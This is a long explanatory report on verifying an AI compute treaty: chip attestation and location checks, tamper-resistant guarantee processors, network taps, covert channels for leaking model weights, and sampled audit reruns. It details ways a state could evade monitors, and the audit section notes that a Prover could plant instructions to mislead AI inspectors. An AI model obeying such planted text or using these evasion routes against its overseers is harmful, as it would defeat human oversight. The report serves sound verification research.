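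Even if the figure is right, Fleet Intelligence covers only a small share of NVIDIA's chips. A few months earlier, an NVIDIA spokesperson had spoken of "tens of millions of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that NVIDIA sells) in approved countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If most of those are data-center chips, Fleet Intelligence covers less than 1 percent of them. The article also reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 restricted chips in the network of a Chinese state company through a maintenance tool that outsiders could reach, but could not tell where the chips physically were. Careless owners can evidently reveal their chips this way, but a state hiding chips from treaty inspectors would presumably disconnect such tools.

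China objected to location functions before NVIDIA released any. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and said that American experts had revealed mature location and remote shutdown technology in NVIDIA's chips (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). NVIDIA denied this, and its chief security officer published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*).

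Supporters of location checks answer that the checks would be public, unlike a back door, which is hidden and undocumented. NVIDIA has released the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on the customer's server, and says the program cannot change the server's settings. Outsiders can check that claim, but they cannot check all the firmware inside the chip in the same way, and a company that can update the firmware to add a location check could also add other functions.

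The regulator's statement is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers fear, because the government also wants companies to buy domestic chips. It still matters for a treaty because the first widely used location system will be one that an American company runs to enforce American export controls, largely against China. Engineers will learn from that system how often compliant chips fail the check, but its use against China may make it harder for Chinese negotiators to accept the same function as a neutral inspection tool.

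### Attestation

Location checks rely on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. In Fleet Intelligence, a program on the server requests measurements of the chip's current software and settings. The chip signs them with a key that NVIDIA has certified. A service run by NVIDIA compares the measurements with the values expected for an unaltered chip and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the customer requests it.

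Fleet Intelligence monitors the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it provides attestation only for the newer two. Hopper chips may still be capable of attestation. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated delay-based location on H100s, using the chip's ability to prove its identity.

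A pass shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not what it has been computing, because a chip running that firmware can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. To check the sample rule, the firmware would also have to count operations and sign the total. At 10^15 useful operations a second, each busy chip would report about 8.6×10^19 operations a day, and the Verifier could add up the reports.

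Even an accurate total would not show whether a training run had broken the limit, because the 1.16 million chip-days needed to reach it could be used for one illegal run or a thousand legal ones. The firmware would therefore have to record which chips worked together and, at intervals, a hash of the model's weights, so that inspectors could follow a model from one job to the next. NVIDIA's published checks don't record which chips worked together or hash the model's weights.

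### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data from the people who run the computer. For example, a hospital might want to analyse patient records on rented chips without letting the cloud company read them. The server's main processor creates a sealed-off environment for the hospital's program and exchanges encryption keys with the AI chip, so anyone watching the connection between the two sees only encrypted data. Before sending any records, the hospital asks for attestation of both processors. Intel offers one arrangement in which its own service checks the main processor and forwards the AI chip's attestation to NVIDIA to be checked.

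Harack's plan for inspecting a private model with agreed software would use this protection. The attestation would show the Verifier that only the agreed program had produced the answer.

The protected modes in commercial processors do not fit a treaty well. A hospital that uses them in the cloud worries about a curious employee or a hacked cloud company, and the cloud company would lose customers if it were caught stealing data. Under a treaty, the machine's owner is a government that may keep it in a laboratory for years. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access and inexpensive equipment defeated the protected modes of current Intel and AMD server processors. Both manufacturers exclude such physical attacks from the protection they promise.

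Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies, would also decide whether a chip passes the check, so China would have to trust their services' results for American data centers. An agreement could give the job to a joint service that holds reference values for each approved chip, but the original keys would still come from the manufacturer. Confidential computing can also make inspection harder, because the protection that hides a hospital's records would hide a forbidden job equally well unless the agreement requires a record that inspectors can read.

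### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a design meant for treaties from the start. It adds a second, simpler processor beside the AI chip and puts both in a tamper-resistant enclosure.

The second device, the guarantee processor, monitors the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip. It can sign statements about them or, in stricter versions, block a job that breaks the rules. Both sides would be able to read its design and software. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the processor. If sensors detect an attempt to get in, the device erases its keys. The chip can then no longer produce valid statements and may stop working altogether.

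Under the sample rule, the guarantee processors in a cluster could share a budget of 10^26 operations for each undeclared model. Once the cluster used it up, the processors would stop passing data between servers until the operator presented a signed permission. The processors could also attach the running total to a hash of the weights. The count for a second run that started from those weights would then continue from the first run's total, so a Prover could not evade the limit by splitting one large run into two.

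The device is called "flexible" because governments can change its rules without replacing the hardware. An update takes effect only if the agreed parties, perhaps both governments, have signed it. This prevents either government from secretly loosening the limits or turning the device into a spying tool. But both must also approve any fix for a security flaw, and a government that was exploiting the flaw would have a reason to delay.

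The parties would also have to decide what happens if they stop cooperating. If permissions expire unless both governments renew them, either one can shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign. If permissions never expire, a government that lawfully leaves the agreement may own chips that still enforce it. A version that only reports violations avoids both problems, since withdrawal ends the reports, but the Verifier can respond only after a violation has occurred. China has accused NVIDIA of having remote shutdown technology, so a reporting version looks much easier to negotiate.

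The enclosure is also hard to engineer. Banks have long kept encryption keys in small devices that erase the keys when someone opens them. Those devices give off little heat, whereas a modern AI chip uses about a kilowatt and needs thick power connections, fast data links and often liquid cooling, all of which must pass through the enclosure wall. The tamper sensors must also tolerate years of vibration and repairs. If they wrongly disabled one chip in a thousand each year, a stock of 10 million would lose 10,000 chips a year, worth roughly $300 million at the price of an H100.

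### What today's chips can do

The functions are at very different stages:

| Function | On chips in use today | Still needed for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Available on recent data-center chips | Keys that a state cannot extract |
| Rough location | Possible through a software or firmware update | Landmarks that both sides trust |
| Proof of approved firmware | Part of NVIDIA's service for its newest two generations | A checking service that neither side controls |
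| Protected computation | Available against ordinary cloud operators | Resistance to physical attack by the owner |
| Signed record of workloads | Not part of NVIDIA's published checks | New firmware and perhaps new circuits |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | At the stage of design and early development | Finished hardware, made in large numbers |

Engineers could build a crude FlexHEG around an existing server, with the guarantee processor on the server's network connection and the enclosure around the whole machine. They would not have to wait for a new chip, but the processor could monitor only the data entering or leaving the server. The full design has to be built into a new generation of chips.

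Replacing existing chips would take many years. Suppose chip companies needed three years to design and mass-produce a suitable generation, and the world's stock of AI compute started at 10 million H100-equivalents and doubled every year. The stock would reach 80 million before the first new chip went on sale. Three years later, the older chips would provide at most an eighth of the world's compute. But if 5 percent of them failed each year, nearly 70 million H100-equivalents of them would still work, and 3,200 are enough to break the sample rule in a year.

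A plan that only has to keep hidden projects far behind the leaders could still work if an eighth of the stock were older chips without these functions. Under an absolute limit on training, governments would have to keep counting the older chips, fit them with external devices or retire them. Functions built into future chips are therefore poor candidates for the first years of a strict agreement.

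### The case for built-in functions

The best argument for location checks is scale. If an inspector can open servers and check 200 chips a day, checking 10 million chips takes 50,000 working days, or about 200 inspectors for a year. A network of landmark servers could check the location of all 10 million in a day, and inspectors would then visit only the chips that failed.

Built-in functions could also measure activity more precisely than anything outside the chip. The chip has to handle the weights and data in usable form, even when the connections around it carry only encrypted traffic. A monitor inside the chip could in principle identify the model and count the operations exactly, then release a single number. Inspectors who measure power or traffic from outside have to infer what happened, and a Prover may be able to offer an innocent explanation for their readings.

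Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for much of this technology. Developers want to stop thieves from copying their model weights, and cloud customers want proof that nobody has altered the machines they rent. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence for free to help find failing chips and badly configured software. If attestation becomes a standard commercial feature, governments will be able to use a large installed base that customers and security researchers have examined for years. A device used only by treaty inspectors would get much less scrutiny.

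Commercial demand for such protections is limited, however. Customers pay for protection against thieves and dishonest staff, but few would pay for an enclosure that can withstand tampering by a government laboratory, or for a processor that could report them to a foreign state.

### Trusting a rival's chips

The side that did not design the chip has more to fear. If American inspectors check NVIDIA chips in China, China will worry that the chips leak secrets or can shut down its data centers. If they check Huawei chips there, the Americans will worry that the chips report whatever Beijing wants. Chinese inspectors would likewise worry that nearly every chip in the United States reports whatever Washington wants. Nuclear specialists addressed these worries for simple electronics by designing equipment jointly and dismantling randomly chosen units, but both methods are much harder to apply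 to an AI chip.

Hidden alterations to a chip are difficult to find, but it is now sometimes possible to detect them. In 2023 a German team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy deliberately made 40 changes across the design files of four chips, then compared the files with microscope images of the chips. Their software found 37 of the changes. The three it missed all involved the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometers, and current AI chips have far finer ones. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements.

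The comparison destroys the chip and requires a design file that can be trusted. NVIDIA is very unlikely to give China the full plans for its latest product, and the US government is very unlikely to allow it. Even with complete plans, the comparison would miss a back door that the designer had put in them. To find it, an inspector would have to understand the whole design.

FlexHEG is designed so that both sides need to trust only the guarantee processor. That processor can be simple and open, and a factory could make it with older technology, whose larger features are easier to examine. The AI chip beside it can remain secret. This is an improvement, but it works only if the guarantee processor can monitor everything relevant. A complicated chip made by the Prover might disguise some of its work in the traffic that the guarantee processor monitors, and the processor would then sign a record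 that is accurate about the traffic but misleading about the work.

The owner could also attack the chips physically, and the difficulty would depend on whether each chip had to be attacked separately. If extracting one key took a laboratory a week, defeating the 3,200 chips needed for a forbidden year-long run would take one laboratory 62 years, or a hundred laboratories about seven months. That would be a serious obstacle, and the effort might itself attract notice. But if the first success revealed a flaw that worked on every chip of that model, defeating the remaining 3,199 would take almost no further work, and the chance of catching a violation could fall from nearly certain to nearly zero without the Verifier knowing.

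### Tests that could narrow the dispute

Delay-based location would be the easiest to test. Governments or companies could put a few thousand chips at known sites, have a separate team secretly move some of them and try to conceal it, and publish the missed moves and false alarms. The accuracy figures of 20 to 60 miles are of little use for predicting how the system performs when an owner is trying to defeat it. Data from NVIDIA's fleet of 100,000 chips could quickly show how often the system fails in ordinary use, if the company shared it.

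Skilled attackers could also measure the cost of physical tampering, if they had enough time and chips they could keep. The useful results would be the cost of the first successful attack, the cost of each later one, and whether the attack left marks an inspector could find. Huizenga's text would already have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating possible future mechanisms on a large scale. For a treaty, Chinese and American laboratories would each have to attack the equipment, since neither government would rely on the other's estimate.

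To test how well hidden alterations can be detected, a neutral laboratory could repeat the German experiment at the feature sizes of a proposed guarantee processor, without telling the searchers what had been changed. If they found all of 300 planted changes, the miss rate for changes of that kind would probably be below 1 percent. If they missed a few dozen, the processor should probably use older technology. The parties could also build the same open design in two countries and check whether both versions reported the same workloads in the same way.

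These tests cover only attacks that someone thought to try. A government might still reasonably suspect that a rival's intelligence service was keeping a better attack secret, particularly for a chip the rival had designed and made. Each side could make its own equipment for the cables outside the server and keep it much simpler than an AI chip, which would reduce that suspicion but not remove it.

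## Recording a data center's traffic with network taps

A network tap copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. Telephone companies use them for lawful wiretaps, and the German stock exchange uses 60 in Frankfurt to keep precise records of trading. Under an AI agreement, the Verifier would put taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The Prover could not then change its account of what had gone in and out.

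A cluster is of little use to its owner unless instructions can get in and results can get out. If every byte that leaves follows from the bytes that entered and the models the Prover has declared, no secret result has left by cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, aims only to show this. Its taps do not stop a secret job from running. A Prover could train a forbidden model and leave it on the cluster's disks until the agreement collapsed, so the Verifier also needs evidence of how the chips were used.

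### One request through the tap

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request crosses the internet encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data center decrypts it. The tap sits between the gateway and the servers, so the request reaches the tap as plain text. The answer returns along the same cable a few words at a time, mixed with other customers' conversations, technicians' commands and file transfers.

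Networks send data in small parcels called packets. The tap groups the packets and computes a hash of each group's contents. It does not interpret the contents, so one group may hold the end of the contract summary and the beginning of somebody else's recipe. Cankaya wants the tap to be this simple so that it can be built from fixed circuits without software, which leave hackers very little to attack.

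The tap sends the hashes over an optical fiber that branches, so the Prover and the Verifier both receive them. Each records the arrival time on its own clock. The tap adds no timestamps, because a rigged tap could hide messages in the last digits of a very precise timestamp. The Prover then computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match the tap's output, the Verifier has received the correct hashes and no other data.

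The Prover keeps the plain text in the building, along with a manifest that lists the objects each run of hashes covers. For example, the manifest might show that the hashes between two given times cover the answer to a particular request. The Verifier may see a version of the manifest with only general labels. It can later choose any hash and demand the data behind it, which the Prover must submit to a sealed facility for checking.

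Hashing makes the Verifier's record very small. A cable that carries 100 gigabits a second moves 12,500 megabytes a second. If the tap reduces each megabyte to a 32-byte hash, the Verifier receives:

12,500 × 32 = 400,000 bytes a second = 3.2 megabits a second

The Verifier would store about 35 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry. The Prover would have to keep about a million gigabytes a day if the cable were always full.

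The Prover can afford to store the recorded traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that 100,000 chips answering prompts at full speed would send out 40 gigabytes a second, most of it formatting wrapped around each token. Hard disks to hold a year of this traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of what the data center costs.

The two sides would also have to agree on how many packets to group under each hash. Larger groups mean fewer hashes, but the Prover has to submit more data for each one the Verifier challenges. If a single hash covered a whole month, the checkers would have to rerun the whole month. Very small groups endanger privacy. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. By the paper's calculation,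 one specialised chip could guess ordinary text up to about seven tokens long within a month. Grouping a hundred packets under each hash would make guessing impractical.

### Two sides watching the same light

Neither government trusts its rival's chips, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Only one side has to trust any given processor, and the other side monitors what goes into and out of it. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*. The only parts that both sides need to inspect are a few simple optical ones.

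The passive splitter is the most important of these. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibers fused side by side so that a fixed share of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no electronics and needs no power, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. On the cable that carries the hashes, a splitter gives the Prover an exact copy of what the Verifier receives. This protects the Prover against a rigged tap that sends out stolen data along with the hashes.

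To protect the Verifier, an optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so the Prover cannot send light back up the Prover's branch and disturb the signal. A one-way link also protects the Prover on the cable that brings the Verifier's challenges into the building. Only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light sensor, so the cable cannot carry secrets out.

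A rigged tap could send correct hashes and still leak information by slightly varying the timing, wavelength or polarization of the light pulses. The Prover therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which converts the light into an electrical signal and re-emits it from a separate laser on a fixed schedule, so that only the ones and zeros get through. This device also gives the Prover a chance to change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-emitted signal to the Verifier's tap, which compares it with what it sent.

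A dishonest Prover could also hide messages in the customer traffic. Every packet has a header with addresses and numbers, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, a server opening a connection picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits of a hidden message. To counter this, the design adds an "active warden", a device that overwrites such fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. The warden keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right place.

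Some of the warden's new values must be random, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. If one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. So each side's device commits to a number, and then the devices reveal both numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as one side is honest, and both sides can check that the warden used it. The Prover also places splitters before and after any tap that handles live traffic, so that it can check that the tap has not edited its customers' data.

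These cross-checks reveal a disagreement but do not settle it. Cankaya leaves open how to send an alarm that a hostile government cannot suppress. A tap rigged to send wrong hashes could also leak one bit with each one, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many faults to tolerate.

### At the boundary or between the chips

The traffic at the boundary is fairly light and easy to interpret, because it consists of prompts, answers, files and commands. Two much busier networks run inside the data center. One connects the chips to storage, and its traffic shows which datasets and weights they load. The other connects the chips to one another and carries the intermediate results of their calculations.

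*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) compares these options for a block of 256 H100s. At full use, the block's answers to prompts come to about 0.77 gigabits a second. The links between the block's chips and other blocks can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second, over 250,000 times as much. Nobody could record all of that, and an active warden would slow the calculations down.

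He proposes putting a passive splitter on each of these links and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. The recorder would capture about 0.01 percent of the traffic. The Prover could not predict which link would be recorded next, and a large training run spread over many blocks has to keep using these links. If a secret job produced 2 percent of the traffic, 150 random samples would have a 95 percent chance of including some of it. To recognise the secret job's traffic, the checkers would have to match each sample to a declared job, so the Prover would have to label its transfers with the job and the training step.

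Taps between the chips give direct evidence of secret training, whereas a tap at the data center's boundary can only catch the training's instructions or results. But much of the traffic between chips is hard to tap. Within a rack, chips usually communicate over copper wires, and electrical signals at these speeds cannot be split as easily as light, so a tap would have to read the signal and send it on. This adds delay and requires help from the manufacturer. Cankaya expects that production of such taps could not begin for at least a year.

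The groups of chips whose internal traffic taps could miss are also growing. NVIDIA already connects 72 chips by copper in one rack and is moving towards 576. Cankaya thinks one such rack could train what counted as a leading model in early 2026, though he offers no calculation. Google joins more than 9,000 of its chips into a single pod. If taps recorded only the links between pods, they could miss an entire training run. Running at the usual rate for an H100, 9,000 chips would break the sample rule in 129 days.

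Splitters also take light away from the working link. Cankaya would divert only 5 or 10 percent, but concludes from Meta's measurements of its own equipment that even a 10 percent split would cause noticeably more failures across a large fleet. Links that use the cheaper type of fiber for short distances have too little light to spare, so operators would have to replace their transceivers, the parts that send and receive the light.

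### Costs for a ten-billion-dollar site

The boundary taps are cheap because the traffic is light. A site with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second in answers to prompts. Since Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the boundary, he allows for a hundred times as much. He estimates that 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each could handle it:

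150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

A real site of that size, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01 percent.

For the links between blocks, the splitters, switch and recorder cost about $25,000 per block, or 0.2 percent of the block's $12 million price. Tapping links within a block can raise this to 1.5 percent, partly because of the transceivers. On the storage network, the taps could hash everything for $35,000 to $60,000 per block. These percentages give the following costs for a $10 billion site:

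| Location of taps | What they record | Share of site cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | All traffic, as hashes | Under 0.01% | Under $1 million |
| Storage network | All traffic, as hashes | 0.3 to 0.5% | $30 to 50 million |
| Between chips | Random samples | 0.2 to 1.5% | $20 to 150 million |

All three together would cost roughly $50 million to $200 million. The estimates cover only materials, not guards, installation or protection against other ways of getting data out. Even if these other items cost ten times as much as the boundary taps, the total would be about 0.1 percent of the site's cost. The estimates for taps between chips are much less certain, because they depend on how much light the links can lose and still work.

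An outage could cost far more than the equipment. Cankaya estimates that an operator can earn $100,000 a day from one block by answering prompts. At that rate, a fault that cut off all 200,000 chips would cost nearly $80 million a day in lost revenue, so operators would insist on spare taps.

Equipment supply is a problem only for taps inside the data center. Covering a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 58,600 optical switches, one for each block of chips. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one market forecast puts production above 50,000 a year by 2029. Cankaya would therefore start with taps at the data center's boundary, add storage taps within months or a year, and extend the system to the links between chips over several years.

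### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

The warden can clean up packet headers but cannot rewrite the chatbot's answers. A chatbot generates each token partly at random. When the checkers rerun a request, tiny rounding differences can produce a different token, so they have to accept occasional mismatches. A dishonest Prover could deliberately create mismatches that encode a message and have its agents pose as customers to collect the answers.

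*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the capacity of this code at about 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier experiments. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At this speed, the Prover could smuggle the trillion-byte model from the earlier examples out of the building in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is answering prompts and the Prover controls every answer. But a run that breaks the sample rule takes ten thousand chips almost four months, so a Prover could accept a much slower transfer of the result.

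In his research note, by contrast, Cankaya guesses that strict rules on the format and order of outgoing data could limit hidden messages at the boundary to a total of roughly 100 bits a second. Sending the same model out at that rate would take about 2,500 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400,000, and much of the gap probably depends on whether a rerun can reproduce the original answers exactly. Until someone demonstrates exact reproduction on a large commercial system, inspectors cannot rely on a boundary tap to keep a secret model inside.

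Short messages would get out in either case. At 100 bits a second, a thousand-word answer takes about eight minutes. A Prover that wanted a secret model only for occasional advice could use it inside the data center without removing the weights. It could easily send in questions, because customers' prompts can contain anything and the design does not limit incoming hidden messages.

### Encrypted traffic and links between sites

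Encryption causes little trouble if the Prover holds the keys. A tap can hash the encrypted data, and the Prover can store the keys and supply them to the sealed facility after the connection ends. But if the Prover could choose the keys freely, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides might have to generate the keys jointly, as they do with the warden's random numbers.

Under confidential computing, even the operator lacks the encryption keys. A tap could still record hashes of the traffic, but nobody could later show what the encrypted data had contained. The parties would have to ban such encryption on tapped links, or put the checks inside the protected chip and trust its manufacturer. A ban would remove protection from customers such as hospitals. Cankaya replies that a tap can help expose an operator that steals customers' data, and that most AI chips still communicate with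 one another unencrypted. NVIDIA is extending encryption to more of its internal links, so the conflict between encryption and inspection will grow.

If two sites training one model together exchange a trillion bytes of adjustments every ten seconds, the link between them carries 800 gigabits a second. That is more than 200,000 chips would generate in answering prompts, but well within the capacity that Cankaya allows for. The traffic would be easy to hash, but storing it would take nearly 9 million gigabytes a day, unless the Prover could recreate every bit on demand.

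The adjustments could also carry large hidden messages. Each exchange contains 500 billion numbers, so if rounding left one bit of each number unchecked, a single exchange could hide 62 gigabytes. Sixteen exchanges, which take less than three minutes of training, could move a secret model to the other site. The two sites would therefore need to be monitored as one cluster, with taps at both ends of the link and on every other connection out of either site. Both taps on the link would have to be on the data center's side of the Prover's encryption, because nobody can fully guard the territory that the cable crosses between the cities.

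### Ways around the tap

A data center has many more openings than the missile factory at Votkinsk. Each server has several network sockets, often including one for maintenance, and inspectors would have to trace every cable to make sure it led to a tap. Tracing is easier if the operator keeps its networks physically separate, since an inspector can then see where a cable goes without relying on a switch's settings.

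Data can also escape without passing through a network cable. In laboratory experiments, researchers have made a computer's memory circuits transmit data by radio at about 1,000 bits a second to a receiver three meters away, and at about 100 bits a second to one seven meters away. At the faster rate, sending the trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most important of these hidden routes, and proposes radio jamming and electrical filters. He thinks inspectors can realistically keep leaks below a few thousand bits a second but should not aim for zero. Rooms built for secret government work have better shielding, but manufacturers assemble much of the equipment for them by hand and in small numbers.

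A technician could move data much faster with a memory card, since a trillion bytes fits on a card the size of a fingernail. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, the equipment they touch, the tap's cables and the outside of the building. Radio and sound sensors would send the Verifier only alarms. Broken disks would need the same attention as broken chips, because a technician could carry a model out on a supposedly faulty disk.

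*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes that this guarding works but does not explain how to do it. Guarding may account for much of the difficulty and cost. The guards would have to watch a busy commercial building for years, and one undetected cable could make the whole record of hashes misleading. Cankaya also has no settled method for installing the taps securely or powering them, which matters because the Prover controls the building's electricity.

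### What engineers have built so far

When the full design was published in April 2026, it existed only on paper and in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a 100-gigabit cable can carry. The separate parts are further along. Commercial taps already work at up to 400 gigabits a second, and in 2020 researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden fast enough for a 100-gigabit cable, though its users had to trust the switch. Cankaya would prefer a warden made of fixed circuits but knows of nobody who has built one.

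The hardware pilots have so far produced little information about taps. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system the firm is building to rerun workloads, which includes network taps. Amodo is also studying whether splitters leave enough light on the fastest links, which is the main uncertainty in the cost of tapping traffic between chips.

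More results exist for a simpler device that slows a connection instead of recording it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the data passing between chips could separate training from inference. It also cites an Amodo prototype that uses programmable network cards to restrict individual trays of chips. Such a limit could stop a cluster from training large models, and nobody would have to store or check its traffic. But it would not show which model was answering prompts, or for what purpose.

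Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team will build verification equipment and another will try to defeat it. One of the project's goals is to detect network traffic above an approved level. That is much easier than accounting for every byte, but the project will test working equipment against attacks, which is what the field lacks most. A first test of the full tap design could use just one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking. Cankaya and his colleagues expect it to take a few engineers a few months.

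## Rerunning sampled workloads in a sealed facility

The hashes from the network taps stop the Prover from altering its records, but they do not show that the records are true. To check that, someone has to rerun a recorded job and see whether it produces the same output. The Verifier cannot do this at its own site, because the record contains customers' messages and the job needs the model's weights. Cankaya therefore proposes rerunning the jobs inside the Prover's data center, in a sealed facility that could be as small as three server racks.

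### One audit from start to finish

Some weeks after the customer asked a chatbot to summarise a contract, the Verifier draws hashes at random from its files, and one of them covers part of that conversation. The Verifier sends the hash into the facility over a one-way link. The Prover, which could not have known that this hash would come up, now has to hand over the data behind it, the matching entries from its manifest, and the technical details of the job, such as the model version and chip type.

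The facility contains at least three small clusters, each with parts from a different supply chain. The Prover trusts one of them, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive identical copies of the data, and each does the same work:

1. It computes the hash of the data and compares it with the Verifier's.
2. It reassembles the customer's request and the chatbot's answer from the packets.
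3. It runs the declared model on the request and compares the result with the recorded answer.
4. It checks the job against the agreement's rules.

The clusters then compare their verdicts. A result leaves the facility only if they agree, and both governments see exactly what leaves. If the job passed, the message may contain only the hashes the Verifier asked about. If the job broke a rule, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

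The last step can be easy or very hard. Comparing a model's hash with a list of approved models is mechanical, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgement. With thousands of audits a day, software would have to make those judgements. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors and cites a design, Agentic Witnessing, in which the inspector can give only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. But the Prover may have written the text an AI inspector has to read, and could include instructions meant to mislead it. As long as the Prover has to keep its records, the Verifier can check old ones again with better software, so a cheating Prover would have to fool later inspectors too.

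Reruns also need fast chips, which neither side can fully examine. Cankaya proposes that each party use a small, simple computer it trusts to direct ordinary AI chips it does not trust. The simple computer gives the chips the model and the request but withholds the answer the Prover claims, so a rigged chip cannot just return that answer. The chip could still detect a secret signal in the request and return an answer arranged beforehand, which is a good reason to repeat the job on clusters with different chips.

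### Three ways an audit can fail

If the Prover cannot produce data that match the hash, Cankaya treats this as an outright failure. A broken disk would be a weak excuse, because the Prover can keep several copies.

If the data matches the hash but the rerun gives a different result, the Prover may have misstated the technical details, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the job may not have been what the Prover claimed. Nobody can tell which from the mismatch alone, so it leads to an investigation, and the two governments have to agree beforehand on who conducts it.

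The clusters may also disagree with one another. If they do, the facility releases no verdict and the disagreement is investigated, since one machine may be faulty or one government may have rigged its own machine.

A cluster rigged by the Verifier could leak secrets through deliberate faults, as a rigged tap could, and Cankaya again counts one bit per fault. The leak could be larger, because the choice of which one of 10,000 audits to spoil conveys about 13 bits. At that rate, with one tolerated fault a day, a thousand-word description of a new training method would take about ten years to leak. The answer to a yes-or-no question would leak on the first day, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter.

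### What a series of clean audits proves

Rerunning every job would take at least as much computing as the original work, so the Verifier relies on a random sample. Let *p* be the share of records that break the rules. If an audit always exposes a bad record, one audit finds nothing with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* audits all find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Verifier wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean result becomes as unlikely as 5 percent:

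(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean audits, the Verifier can conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the records break the rules. After 10,000 clean audits, that limit falls to 0.03 percent. The total number of records makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. In Cankaya's example, a site with 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 10,000 audits would cover one in 1.7 million of a day's requests.

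At 95 percent confidence, a Prover that broke the rules in 0.03 percent of its records would still have a one in twenty chance of passing 10,000 audits. If it broke them in only 0.01 percent, the chance would be more than one in three.

The formula also assumes that an audit recognises every violation it meets. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the bound weakens:

*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*)

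Ten thousand clean audits rule out a violating share above 0.06 percent if *d* is one half, but only above 0.3 percent if *d* is one tenth. The value of *d* will depend on the rule. It should be close to 1 for a ban on unapproved models, because an unapproved model has a different hash. It could be low for a ban on certain uses, and it is zero for a trick that no inspector has thought of, so no number of audits would catch that trick. Cankaya lists the reliability of AI inspectors among his open questions and gives no estimate.

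At a site of 100,000 chips, 0.03 percent of the work equals the output of 30 chips. At the usual rate of 10^15 operations a second each, 30 chips would need more than a century to reach the sample rule's limit of 10^26 operations, but only about four days to pass 10^22, where monitoring would begin under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement.

The figure of 30 chips holds only if the records are similar in size. If one record can cover anything from a short answer to a week's work by a thousand chips, a Prover could put its whole violation into a few very large records, and a random draw would probably miss them. The agreement would have to limit how much work one record can cover, or the Verifier would have to make each record's chance of selection proportional to its size.

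The same sample would also be too small for a whole country. If a state has 10 million chips, 0.03 percent of their work equals the work of 3,000 chips, and 3,200 are enough to break the sample rule in a year. The Verifier would need a million audits to limit undetected work to that of 30 chips. A sample of any size would still miss work that the Prover left out of the records.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

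An audit by rerunning is useful only if an honest job gives the same result twice. On AI chips it often does not, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

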